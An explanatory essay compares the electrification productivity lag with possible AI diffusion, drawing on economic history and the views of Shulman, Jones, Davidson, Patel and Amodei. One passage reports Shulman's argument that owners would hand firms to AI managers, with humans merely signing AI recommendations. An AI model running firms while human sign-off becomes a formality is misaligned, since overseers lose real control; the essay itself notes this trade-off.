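# Would Advanced AI Escape the Decades-Long Lag That Followed Electrification?

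## What was the electrification lag, and why did it last for decades?

The electrification lag is the roughly forty years between the first commercial supply of electric power, in the early 1880s, and the large rise in factory productivity that came with it in the 1920s. Economists often cite it in arguments about artificial intelligence. Electricity is their standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, has uses in most industries and prompts further inventions. The time between such a technology becoming usable and its large effect on output across the economy is its diffusion lag. Many economists expect AI's diffusion lag to be long too, while others think AI will escape a long lag. People tend to conflate AI of today's kind, which human managers adopt and fit into their firms, with a possible future AI that could manage firms itself, and the dispute covers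 both.

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, made the comparison famous in a short 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). He measured the lag from 1881, the date he gave for Thomas Edison's power stations in New York and London, though the New York station, on Pearl Street, began supplying customers on September 4, 1882, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. By 1899, in David's figures, electric light had reached about 3 percent of American homes, and electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. The factory share took roughly two more decades to pass one half.

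Then productivity jumped. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, looked at total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. In American manufacturing it had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so a few lucky trades cannot account for it. The figures that Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, assembled show how late the gains came:

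| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose 28 percent in the twenty years to 1919, while electricity went from a curiosity to the main source of power. It rose another 72 percent in the ten years after that.

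### From shafts to separate motors

A steam-age factory had one engine or water wheel, which turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, so the machines stood in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts and belts turned from morning to night even if few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a room or the entire plant.

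The earliest electric factories kept all of this and replaced only the steam engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the owners put motors in the basement next to the old steam engines, and a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Engineers called this electric line shaft drive. From the 1890s some plants moved to group drive proper, in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft for a cluster of machines. Both are group drive in the loose sense that one motor turns shafts and belts for many machines.

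The gain from group drive was small because energy was a small part of production costs. Managers could switch off an idle department, and less energy was lost to friction, so a plant typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal. But Devine estimates that energy made up only about half a percent to 3 percent of the total cost of production, so these savings cut total costs by less than 1 percent. Group drive had some side benefits, such as lower fire insurance costs, because the floors no longer needed holes for belts. It also gave more freedom in placing whole departments, though the position of the shaft still determined where machines stood within each one.

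Unit drive put a separate motor on each machine. Energy savings alone were a weak reason to adopt it, because each motor had to be strong enough for its own machine's peak load. A plant therefore needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as under group drive, and the equipment usually cost somewhat more. But unit drive also let owners redesign the factory. With no shafting to hold up, roofs and walls could be lighter, and owners could build on a single storey. Machines could stand in the order of the work, so that materials moved forward instead of back and forth. Overhead cranes could travel where the belts had been, and daylight could come in through the roof. One machine could stop, break down or be moved without halting the rest. F. B. Crocker, a Columbia professor who summarized manufacturers' reports in 1901, wrote that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent or more with the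 same floor space, machinery and workers. Those estimates came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, but even a third of that gain would be worth far more than the coal saved.

### Four causes of delay

Most factories took until the 1920s to achieve the large gains from electrification. According to the histories, the delay had four causes: working out the new design, persuading and training people, waiting for old plant to wear out, and waiting for the technology to become better and cheaper.

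By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to win for nearly all large tools, but it took some twenty more years to prevail. The delay owed little to ignorance of the idea and more to the slow work of engineering it into thousands of different machines. Toolmakers built their machines for belts and pulleys, and an engineer named F. B. Duncan complained in 1904 that nothing lasting would happen without "a complete re-design of present machine tools". A 1928 textbook could still report only a trend towards building the motor into the machine. Engineers were also still arguing in 1926 over which plants should keep group drive, which was probably the better choice for some of them.

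Persuading manufacturers and training workers took effort because converting to electric power did not raise output by itself. From 1905, the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation for free in order to sell them power. Workers who could start and stop their motors were making decisions once made in the engine room. According to History News Network's retelling of David's account, these workers needed more training and different contracts to encourage them to take responsibility.

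David and Wright give the most weight to the existing steam-era factories, which still worked and were unprofitable to replace. An owner deciding whether to rebuild compares the full cost of a new factory, including the building, with only the running cost of the old one, because the money spent on the old one is already gone. The new factory therefore has to be much better before replacing the old one makes sense. Many owners instead added motors to their existing factories, which gave them the expense of both systems and few of the benefits of the new one.

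Meanwhile electricity was getting better and cheaper. Early motors, which ran on direct current, sparked and needed attention. The alternating-current motor, on sale from 1892, was smaller, simpler and cheaper, but its speed was hard to vary, which put off many users until factories turned to more specialized machines. The supply of power was a larger obstacle. In 1909 nearly two-thirds of factory motor capacity ran on electricity that the factories generated themselves, and many small firms could not afford a generating plant. Steam turbines and regional networks then brought costs down, and the real price of utility power fell substantially from about 1914 to 1917. By 1919 more than half of motor capacity ran on purchased electricity.

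The order in which industries electrified fits these causes. Clothing, textiles and printing came first because clean air, steady speed and easy control mattered most there. Printers and publishers owned over a quarter of all factory motor capacity in 1889. Later, fast-growing industries had the advantage, and David's examples include tobacco, fabricated metals and transport equipment. These industries were putting up new buildings anyway, and could design them for unit drive and purchased power from the start, with no old plant to write off.

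Newer research disputes part of this story. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) used industry and county data from 1890 to 1940 to compare places near early hydroelectric plants with places further away, and industries that used a lot of energy with those that used little. Where electricity arrived, labour productivity rose quickly and stayed higher, and new investment and reorganization soon followed. In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron (2025) studied individual establishments in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 and found that productivity and output rose in those that electrified relative to those that did not. Better-run firms may have electrified first, which would make Damron's result overstate the effect of electrification.

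The national share of electric drive did rise slowly, so the lag was real, but both findings change the explanation for it. If factories with access to cheap power reorganized quickly, then redesign and training delayed electrification less than David supposed, and the supply of power and the life of old plant delayed it more. This matters for AI because a technology can be quick to deliver but slow to reorganize around, or the reverse.

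### The 1920s in America and Britain

Electric motors were only one cause of the surge in manufacturing productivity. In his 1990 paper, David statistically linked about half of the acceleration to growth in motor capacity. He and Wright later identified expensive labour as a second cause. Immigration from Europe had averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914, but the war cut it off and legislation then restricted it. After 1920, the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers who paid that much wanted steady workers they could train. Workers were changing jobs less often, and American high schools were producing suitable recruits. Investment conditions were also good in the 1920s, so firms had the money to build the new kind of factory.

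The First World War may have caused some of the delay. Japan electrified over the same years with a much smoother rise in productivity. David and Wright suggest from this that the war held back the rebuilding of American factories, which were partly catching up in the 1920s.

Britain started later than the United States. According to *The false start*, a history of British electrification in the 1880s, the industry got going in earnest only after 1888, when Parliament amended the Lighting Act of 1882, and even then it had a weak engineering base. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, yet by the end of the 1930s its manufacturers had about as much electric drive as American ones. A country that starts later can copy a finished design without repeating the pioneer's mistakes, so the length of the lag depended on the country and the starting date used.

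Electrification brought a smaller productivity gain in Britain. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937, up from 0.6 percent before the war but far below the American rate of the 1920s. David and Wright point to American firms' longer experience of high wages and to schooling, since Britain's apprenticeships were in decline and the country had put little in their place. The recent rise in wages cannot explain the difference, because manufacturing wage costs rose about as fast in Britain as in the United States between 1913 and 1924. Britain also had an overvalued pound and was losing export markets.

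### Computers and the productivity J-curve

David wrote about dynamos to explain a puzzle about computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and the puzzle became known as the productivity paradox. Firms were buying computers in bulk, yet American total factor productivity, which had grown by about 1.4 percent a year from 1929 to 1966, barely grew at all from 1966 to 1989. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, described three explanations. The first was that the statistics might be missing real gains, and the second was that enthusiasts might have oversold the machines. David favored the third, that the economy was partway through a changeover that needed new equipment, skills, forms of organization and habits of mind, and that such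 changes typically take decades.

On this view, the United States in the late 1980s was about as far along in adopting computers as its factories had been in adopting electricity around 1900. In a parallel to group drive, many companies used their new personal computers as terminals for the old mainframe and left the work unchanged. David and Wright argued from this history that it was too early to be disappointed, but that it could not be used to predict a surge or how fast computers would spread.

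Economists call a related pattern the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first falls, while firms make investments that statistics miss, and later rises. According to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, learning and investment absorb effort before they add to output, so an invention can seem to do harm at first. Suppose a firm of 100 people takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign its work around a new machine. Output falls by a tenth. The statistics still count everyone's hours, so measured productivity also falls by a tenth, even though the ten have developed a valuable new procedure. When the procedure takes effect, output rises with no matching rise in recorded inputs. American factories before 1929 fit the curve only loosely. Their output per unit of capital fell and then recovered, but their output per hour rose throughout.

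Spending of this kind, on the buildings, equipment, skills and new procedures that a technology needs before it delivers its full benefits, is called complementary investment. Sceptics expect AI's full benefits to come only after such investment. Those who think AI will escape the lag make three claims. The first is that sufficiently capable AI could do the reorganizing itself, including the planning and managing that took people decades. The second is that software spreads faster than machinery because it reaches users through computers and networks already in place. The third is that people have taken up chatbots so quickly that the old delay is already disappearing.

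## Could AI carry out the reorganization and investment itself?

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has thought about the economics of advanced AI for some twenty years, believes AI could carry out the reorganization and investment itself. He has in mind AGI, here meaning AI that can do essentially every cognitive task that human workers do, including management. Most of his argument does not apply to the chatbots and coding agents that human managers now fit into their firms. Shulman set out the industrial side of his argument in 2023, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He was explaining how quickly factories and robots could multiply and did not mention electrification, but his argument bears on three causes of the electrification lag: design, training and the working life of old factories and equipment.

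### AI managers, human hands

In Shulman's sequence, AI improves its own software first, because a better program can run at once on existing chips. It then directs people to do physical work. Robot hands are expensive, and manufacturers make only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, but there are billions of human hands and billions of smartphones with cameras and microphones. An AI could watch a task through a worker's phone or headset and explain each movement, so that an untrained person could do skilled work. Even on a factory floor, Shulman argued, employers mostly pay people to look and decide. If physical motion is about a tenth of all work and AI takes over the rest, office workers can do manual work too, and a rich country's supply of manual labour rises about tenfold.

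Help of this kind would have sped up electrification. Many copies of an AI engineer could have redesigned thousands of kinds of machines at once, and workers with an AI expert advising them through a headset would have needed much less training.

Shulman would build robots in bulk by converting car plants. Car makers produce more than 60 million vehicles a year and have over $2 trillion in annual revenue, compared with tens of billions for makers of industrial robots. He estimates that the same mass of machinery, built as human-sized robots, would come to about a billion robots a year. His precedent is the Second World War, when American industry switched from civilian to military goods over several years without superhuman managers. That is good evidence that a plant can change its product long before it wears out. But the government was buying the output, and engineers already knew how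 to make much of the equipment. A robot as dexterous as a person would first need a finished design and suppliers for its parts.

Shulman estimated that AI coaching could raise typical productivity around the world five- to tenfold, towards the level of rich countries, but called this a naive view that ignores "the delay of capital adjustment of building new tools for the workers". Even with perfect coaching, a labourer without a crane still has to lift by hand. David and Wright put the most weight on this kind of delay when they explained the slow electrification of factories.

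### Who decides to reorganize

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman again in 2024 for 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, suggested that firms were adopting AI slowly because human managers have to work out where to use it, how to fit it into the organization and how to supervise the people working on it. He expected this to keep applications far behind what was technically possible. But once an AI is a better chief executive than any human a firm could appoint, the firm can let it decide how to adopt AI, and Wiblin expected "quite a fast flip" at that point.

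Shulman called this very important. He added that management would be one of the first jobs to go to AI, because chips would be scarce at first and their owners would use them where they earn the most. In the United States, jobs that pay more than $100 an hour are mostly in management or need detailed technical knowledge.

If Wiblin is right, adoption will stay slow until AI can do managers' work, and then speed up sharply. Slow adoption today is therefore weak evidence against him, since sceptics and believers both expect it. Even if he is right, a firm whose human managers are fitting today's AI into its work still has to make the complementary investments itself and go through any J-curve that comes with them.

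Wiblin also asked whether owners would hand over so much authority. Shulman thought profit would persuade them, since a firm that refused might go bankrupt. If the law required a human decision, a person could sign what the AI recommended, as chief executives and politicians already sign memos their staff wrote. Wiblin agreed that cautious firms would follow once bolder ones had shown better results.

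The history of unit drive is less encouraging, because it took about twenty years to prevail after most observers expected it to. Owners may have other reasons to wait even when they are sure which method is better. They would also want to see a track record before trusting an AI with the company, and that takes time to build. If a human reads and questions each recommendation before signing, the firm slows to human speed again.

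### Would the returns pay for fast construction?

Shulman responds to the capital delay by arguing that returns would be high enough to pay for building quickly. He reasons from payback time, the time a machine must run before the value it produces equals its cost. In the 2024 interview, he supposed that an AI chip costing about $30,000 could, with good enough software, do the work of a skilled person who earns $100 an hour. The chip would then pay for itself in 300 hours, or twelve and a half days of continuous running. In the earlier interview, he considered a $50,000 robot that produces a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year. At $300,000 a year, it would pay for itself in two months.

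These prices assume that factories last. A firm that uses a factory for ten years charges roughly a tenth of its cost to each year's output, but if the factory had to pay for itself in one year, the firm would have to charge the full cost to that year's output. Shulman therefore multiplied capital costs by about ten. Even if the whole price of the chip rose tenfold, to $300,000, it would pay for itself in 3,000 hours, or about four months. The real increase might be much smaller. TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. To recover the $100 billion in one year on top of its normal revenue, it would have to charge about 2.4 times as much.

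Unlike the argument for chips, the argument for fast robot production depends on costs falling. A tenfold rise would take the $50,000 robot to $500,000, with a payback time of 20 months. Shulman expected mass production, better designs and the removal of human labour costs to cut costs by a factor of ten or more, which would bring the payback time back under a year.

Both calculations also assume that the price of the work stays constant. A chip earns $100 an hour only as long as the alternative is a person who charges that much, and the price will fall as chips multiply. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, described a similar fall in computer prices in his San Francisco Fed talk *AI and Economic Growth* (2025). The share of American GDP that went to pay for computers rose from about 2.5 to 3.1 percent in the 1990s and then fell to about 2 percent, because prices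 dropped faster than quantities grew. Investors therefore can't assume that later AI workers would pay for themselves in two weeks, even if the first ones could.

### Old plant and the length of the lag

Even when new factories earn high returns, it makes sense to replace an old one only if the full cost of a new factory is lower than the running cost of the old one. Suppose the old factory costs $80 per unit to run, while a new one would cost $50 per unit to run and another $40 per unit for the building and machines. The owner keeps the old factory because $90 is more than $80. If AI halves the cost of the building and machines, the new factory's full cost falls to $70, and the owner should rebuild.

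AI can also make old factories worth keeping. If AI coaching through headsets cuts the old plant's running cost from $80 to $65, the owner is better off keeping it after all. Rapid progress gives owners another reason to wait, since a factory built this year may be out of date by next year. An owner who fears this needs to recover the whole cost within a year, which raises the original $40 charge to about $400.

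To illustrate how much old plant matters to the total, suppose a 40-year lag consists of 10 years of design, then 10 years of persuasion and training, then 20 years of waiting for old plant to wear out. Suppose also that AI makes design 100 times faster and persuasion and training 10 times faster.

| Stage | Years at the human pace | Years with faster design and training | Years if owners also replace plant early |
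|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Persuasion and training | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Waiting for old plant | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 21.1 | 5.1 |

Even if AI made the first two stages, design and training, instantaneous, the lag would shrink only by about half, leaving 20 years. Replacing plant five times faster would save another 16. These numbers are not a forecast, because the real stages overlapped and the split leaves out the wait for electricity to become better and cheaper. If Fiszbein and colleagues are right that factories with cheap power reorganized quickly, the first two stages took less than 10 years each, and AI could save less time on them.

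But old plant matters little if companies build enough new plant, as the fast-growing industries did when they electrified. If AI-designed factories start with 5 percent of the existing stock's capacity and double every year, after five years they will have 160 percent of its capacity, or about 62 percent of the total, even if no owner has scrapped anything. Shulman's scenario relies mainly on growth of this kind. The question is then whether factories can double every year.

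### Calendar time and regulation

Some steps take a fixed amount of time, no matter how capable the manager is. Shulman raised this objection himself in the 2024 interview, giving the examples of a crystal that needs a certain number of days to grow and hot metal that needs time to cool. Experiments can have the same problem. He replied that researchers can run many experiments in parallel and replace others with simulation, as AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold, has done in biology. He had looked for a process that would stop fast growth altogether, had not found a good candidate, and invited suggestions. His answer is reasonable for any single process, but less reassuring for a factory with thousands of inputs, where one overlooked slow supplier can hold up all production.

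Chip factories are a hard case because they take years to build. Shulman argued that chip firms expand more slowly than they could because they fear demand will fall, and that finding and training skilled staff is one of their biggest difficulties. AI would help with both. He also noted that some makers of complex products have grown by 30 or 50 percent a year for many years, which doubles output in about 2.6 or 1.7 years. That is very fast compared with electrification, but Shulman expects output eventually to double within months.

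Governments could also slow the growth of AI-run industry. Rich countries have made it hard to build housing and nuclear power stations, and Wiblin wondered whether they would obstruct AI in the same way, especially if people found the pace of change frightening. Shulman thought nuclear power was a poor comparison, because a country that gives it up loses only the benefit of somewhat cheaper and cleaner electricity, and the few countries that welcome it cannot supply the rest of the world. He argued that an AI-run industry could grow inside one permissive country, such as the United Arab Emirates, and then spread through trade. The gains in income and military strength would be so large that other governments would find it hard not to follow.

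A permissive country would still need advanced chips. Very few companies can make them, and, as Shulman pointed out, the United States and some of its partners already restrict their export. He also accepted that the great powers might agree to go more slowly for safety, which could cause a significant slowdown. His example of a tolerable slower pace was an economy that doubles every year instead of every month, which would still be far from a forty-year lag.

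### Weak links

Jones makes the most developed case on the other side, and it has two parts. The first, from his 2025 talk, is that electricity and computers took decades to raise GDP because they also needed other innovations, including new factory designs and changes in organization. Shulman and Wiblin expect AI managers to do this design and organizational work, which gives them an answer to his argument.

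The second part is harder to answer. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argued that production is a chain of tasks and that the weakest links limit the whole. In an interview published in June (McDowell, 2026), Jones imagined a chain of 20 links in which machines make 17 infinitely strong, but the other three still limit the chain's strength.

Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. When σ is below 1, every input is essential. If tasks that account for a share *s* of costs become free and unlimited, and everything else stays fixed, output rises by a factor of (1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1−σ)). According to Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, GDP rises by just 19 percent in one of Jones's illustrative calculations, in which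 AI replaces all cognitive labour, or half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2. When σ is 0.5, output doubles, so the result depends heavily on σ, which is difficult to measure.

The formula also leaves out Shulman's main mechanism because it holds the other inputs fixed. In his scenario, office workers replaced by AI move into physical work, where labor is scarce, and then build robots that do more of it. How much this helps depends on how quickly those workers can get tools, so the capital delay still applies.

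Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to estimate how long this process would take. They studied several decades of automation in American industries and found that machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did. In their model, a firm switches from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the gain comes only afterwards, as the machines keep improving. They then ran the model forward, with automation producing new ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

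These simulations are weaker evidence about AI managers than they seem. Jones and Tonetti took the speed of automation from industries that people ran, including the computer industry, so their estimates already include human delays in redesign and persuasion. The model is a good guide to what happens if AI spreads through the economy as earlier machines did, but Shulman and Wiblin dispute whether it will. Jones's fastest scenario also has growth far above the historical average of about 2 percent a year. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that criticizes Jones for assuming automation will come too late, puts growth in that scenario at 13 percent a year by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30 percent.

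Shulman responds to arguments of this type by asking what the weak link would be. Economists often name management, marketing or entrepreneurship, but people do all of these jobs, so an AI that cannot do them is not AGI. Others name physical work, which he thinks people could do until there are enough robots. He also points out that a bottleneck that starts as 1 percent of the economy can dominate it only after everything else has grown enormously. Land and natural resources are better candidates, and both men accept that these could eventually limit growth.

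The two disagree more about the timing than about the eventual outcome. In the interview McDowell published, Jones said that growth would explode in his own growth models if AI and robots could do every task. He saw coding agents already automating software engineering, thought good robots might take another decade, and saw no reason why growth shouldn't be significantly faster within 25 years. But he expected the wider change in work to be gradual and take 30 or 40 years, because some tasks would remain hard to automate. In car plants, for example, people still thread the wiring through the body because robots lack the dexterity.

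Shulman recommended *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that tests economists' objections with numbers. By his account, they found it difficult to choose plausible values that would rule out growth of 30 percent a year once AI can replace human labour. But Erdil and Besiroglu also thought high confidence in such growth was unjustified, and they left open questions about the pace of automation and physical bottlenecks, among others. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because of disagreement about how soon it will arrive.

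## Does digital delivery let AI spread faster than electric power did?

A factory could use electric power only after someone had built a generating plant, run wires and installed motors. A better motor helped only the owners who bought one. Customers need to do much less to start using AI, because most offices already have the necessary computers and internet connections. A developer can therefore offer a new model to all its customers on the day of release. This applies to today's chatbots and coding agents, and would also apply to a future AI that could manage firms.

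Tom Davidson, who studied the economics of advanced AI at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, pointed out in his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* that developers can apply a software improvement to all existing chips immediately. A better chip design takes longer to spread because manufacturers first have to make the chips, and they may need new equipment to do it. If a software improvement makes a model three times as efficient, the same chips can run three times as many copies. Davidson called gains of that size run-of-the-mill in a 2023 interview, 80,000 Hours' *How quickly AI could transform the world*.

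Copying is fast because training a model takes far more computation than running it. Once training ends, the same chips can run many copies. Davidson guessed that the chips OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its best model at the time, could run perhaps a million copies of it. He thought that by the time developers could train an AI to replace every worker at an AI lab, the chips used to train it could run 100 million copies.

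People who expect a very short lag imagine a drop-in AI worker that combines these advantages. This AI system would take over a remote employee's job, using the same software and messages, and the firm would not need to be redesigned. Colleagues would email it as they had emailed the employee, and the firm would need no new building.

### Is an AI worker easier to take on than a person?

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted Shulman's 2023 podcast interview, thinks companies could take on a capable AI worker much more easily than a person. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes talk of diffusion lag as "cope for missing capabilities". He argued that companies hire people all the time, even though good candidates are hard to identify and a bad hire is expensive. An AI could read a company's messages and documents in minutes and pick up whatever its other copies had learned, and a firm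 that liked one copy could order more. Patel also quoted the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who said that skilled immigrants manage to join an economy immediately and that AGI could do whatever they do.

Patel also cited revenue as evidence. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put the AI labs' revenue at roughly 10,000 times less. He concluded that the models were nowhere near as capable as the workers.

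The revenue argument is the weaker of the two. Patel has put the world's wages at more than $50 trillion a year, about 5,000 times the roughly $10 billion in annualized revenue that one lab, Anthropic, had at the start of 2026. Counting other labs would narrow the gap. More importantly, low revenue suggests that AI lacks capability only if capable AI would spread quickly, which is the point in dispute.

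The comparison with hiring doesn't have this problem, but it works best for jobs that don't require a license. Employers, insurers and courts have long experience with human employees, and they know whom to hold responsible when one makes a mistake. Even skilled immigrants don't always start work immediately, since a foreign doctor, for example, often has to requalify before treating patients.

Patel put his argument to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a February 2026 interview. Amodei replied that diffusion delays were real and did not come only from the models' limitations. He said a single developer can start using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, immediately, but a large company has to involve its lawyers, check security and compliance, and set up access for thousands of people. Its leaders also have to decide that spending, say, $50 million makes sense and explain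 the plan to managers two levels below. Start-ups therefore adopt a new product many months before a large food company does.

Amodei sells the product, so he would have a reason to blame customers' procedures if sales were slow. But Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. He called this "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast".

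The delays Amodei listed are also short by historical standards. He had a hunch that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. Patel accepted that company procedures would slow such an AI slightly, and Amodei agreed that today's models are not AGI. They disagree about why firms do not use today's AI more, but neither expects AGI to take decades to spread.

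Anthropic shows how much fast delivery achieves by itself, because its staff can use new models immediately and are keen to do so. Amodei said that some of its engineers no longer wrote any code. Yet he estimated that coding models sped up the company's work by only 15 to 20 percent overall, because other steps still held it back. Six months earlier, he would have estimated 5 percent. Since delivery already took no time, this growth depended on better models and on reducing delays in the other steps.

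### Group drive was a drop-in replacement too

Factory owners who adopted group drive could keep their shafts, belts and buildings, but they cut their total costs by less than 1 percent. If AI followed this pattern, a drop-in AI worker would be easy to adopt but would bring little benefit.

But an AI worker supplies labour, which costs most firms far more than power. Suppose wages are 60 percent of a firm's costs, and AI takes over a fifth of the work for a tenth of the wages. Without reorganizing anything, the firm saves 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 11 percent of its costs, which is more than ten times the saving from group drive. Davidson estimated that automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks would add about $10 trillion a year to a world GDP of about $100 trillion.

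These savings depend on AI that can drop into a job, and Patel gave examples of how today's AI falls short. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher there said developers could easily train a model for that. Patel thought this missed the point because the lab would need one custom model for the way it prepares its slides and another for its next small task, while a person learns each task from a few words of feedback. He had also tried using AI to pick the best clips from his own transcripts. It did a seven-out-of-ten job, but he couldn't teach it to do better, so he still hired people.

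Digital delivery does little to speed up the work of customizing a model for each task in each lab. That work resembles the work of toolmakers, who spent decades building motors into thousands of different machines. Coding has been easier because an agent can read most of what it needs in the existing code, but Patel doubted that many other jobs have such a complete written record. In his essay, he expected AI to need another 5 to 10 years to learn on the job as well as people do. Amodei saw a good chance that developers would achieve this within a year or two, and thought AI could earn trillions of dollars even without learning on the job.

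Even a perfect drop-in AI worker would not deliver all its gains immediately. If an AI analyst finishes a report in a minute but the manager reads it at Friday's meeting, the firm saves the analyst's salary but makes its decision no sooner. To decide faster, the firm has to change how it makes decisions, which is the office equivalent of moving to unit drive.

### Three years for capability, ten for deployment

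In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson modelled how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. The median in his simulations was 2.9 years, which is an estimate of how quickly AI would gain these capabilities, not how quickly it would transform the economy. By "readily" he meant that adapting the work to AI would be profitable and that organizations could do it within a year if they made it a priority.

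The three years therefore describe growth in what AI could do, which Davidson calls capabilities takeoff. He treats growth in its actual effects separately, as impact takeoff. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, list "Assumes no lag between developing and deploying AI" as one of the model's limitations.

He roughly estimated the lag in a post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. If AI reliably did what people wanted, he weakly expected the economy to take about ten years to go from using it in 20 percent of tasks to more than 95 percent. He noted that new technologies typically take decades to affect growth noticeably. He also expected workers and organizations to resist being replaced, and people to be cautious about handing decisions to AI.

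Electric drive rose from 25 percent of factory power in 1909 to 78 percent in 1929, or 53 percentage points in twenty years. Davidson estimates a rise of at least 75 points for AI in about ten years, which would be nearly three times as fast. Comparing those ten years with electrification's forty-year lag would make AI seem four times as fast, but the forty years are counted from a time when almost no factory had electric power.

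AI might also speed up its own deployment. Davidson suggested that superhuman AI could get past some barriers, for example by honestly persuading regulators to let it cure diseases. Labs might also keep their best systems for their own research and then release them all at once. His full report considers a case where adoption delays shrink as AI improves, making impact grow faster than capability, but gives no probability for it. He was more confident that delays would be short in AI research and chip production, because they face fewer regulations and do not depend on customers who may distrust AI.

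He also gave a reason why some firms might never reorganize around partial automation. Handing a fifth of a job to AI is hard when the surrounding work is organized around one person who knows the full context, and firms normally take decades to restructure such work. If AI went from doing 20 percent of tasks to doing all of them in a few years, they would not have time. Many might do little at first and then replace whole jobs. They would avoid much of the complementary investment that partial automation requires, but would see little benefit until late in the process.

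### What copying does not speed up

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the economy. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats AI as comparable to electricity and the internet. According to *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, they divide progress into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies develop products from it, people and firms adopt the products, and the effects spread through the economy as organizations and rules adjust. Instant delivery shortens the time between a finished product and its first use, which was never the longest part of this process.

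Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety and institutions determine how quickly the later stages proceed. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. It could make millions of mistakes because losing a game of chess harms no one. Waymo's driverless cars, by contrast, were tested for years on real roads, where a mistake can kill someone. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened fully driverless rides to the general public in 2020.

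Copying does help with trust, because one copy's safety record is evidence about every identical copy. A hospital cannot use one surgeon's record to judge another in this way. But the record applies only to the version that earned it. If a developer updates the model every few weeks, a hospital has to either test each new version or stay on the old one and lose the benefit of instant updates. This is less of an obstacle for work such as writing marketing material, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct.

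Computers are a good test of digital delivery, because software was already easy to copy in the 1980s and productivity still took years to respond. One explanation, from economist Eli Dourado's *Heretical thoughts on AI*, is that computers, the internet and mobile devices did not address the main bottlenecks in several of the largest industries. Land-use rules limit house building, for instance, and permits hold up energy and transport projects. In medicine, he cited a rise in the cost of clinical trials from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient. Amodei similarly argued that even if AI invented cures, companies would still have to manufacture the drugs and get them through regulators, and Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone.

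Older software also left most of the work to its users. An accountant still has to operate a spreadsheet, but an AI worker could do the accountant's whole job. This is a good reason to expect AI to do more in office work than computers did, but it doesn't remove other delays, such as a builder's wait for planning permission.

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, gives another reason for slow transitions: engines and motors had to improve for decades before most industries could use them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines well, but it burned a lot of coal and its back-and-forth motion was unsuitable for turning machinery. Part of the old lag therefore came from missing capability, which is what Patel says about AI. Digital delivery shortens this part of the lag most. A factory owner with a motor from 1895 had to buy another to benefit from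 ten years of progress, while an AI customer gets the improvement through an update.

### Have lags been getting shorter?

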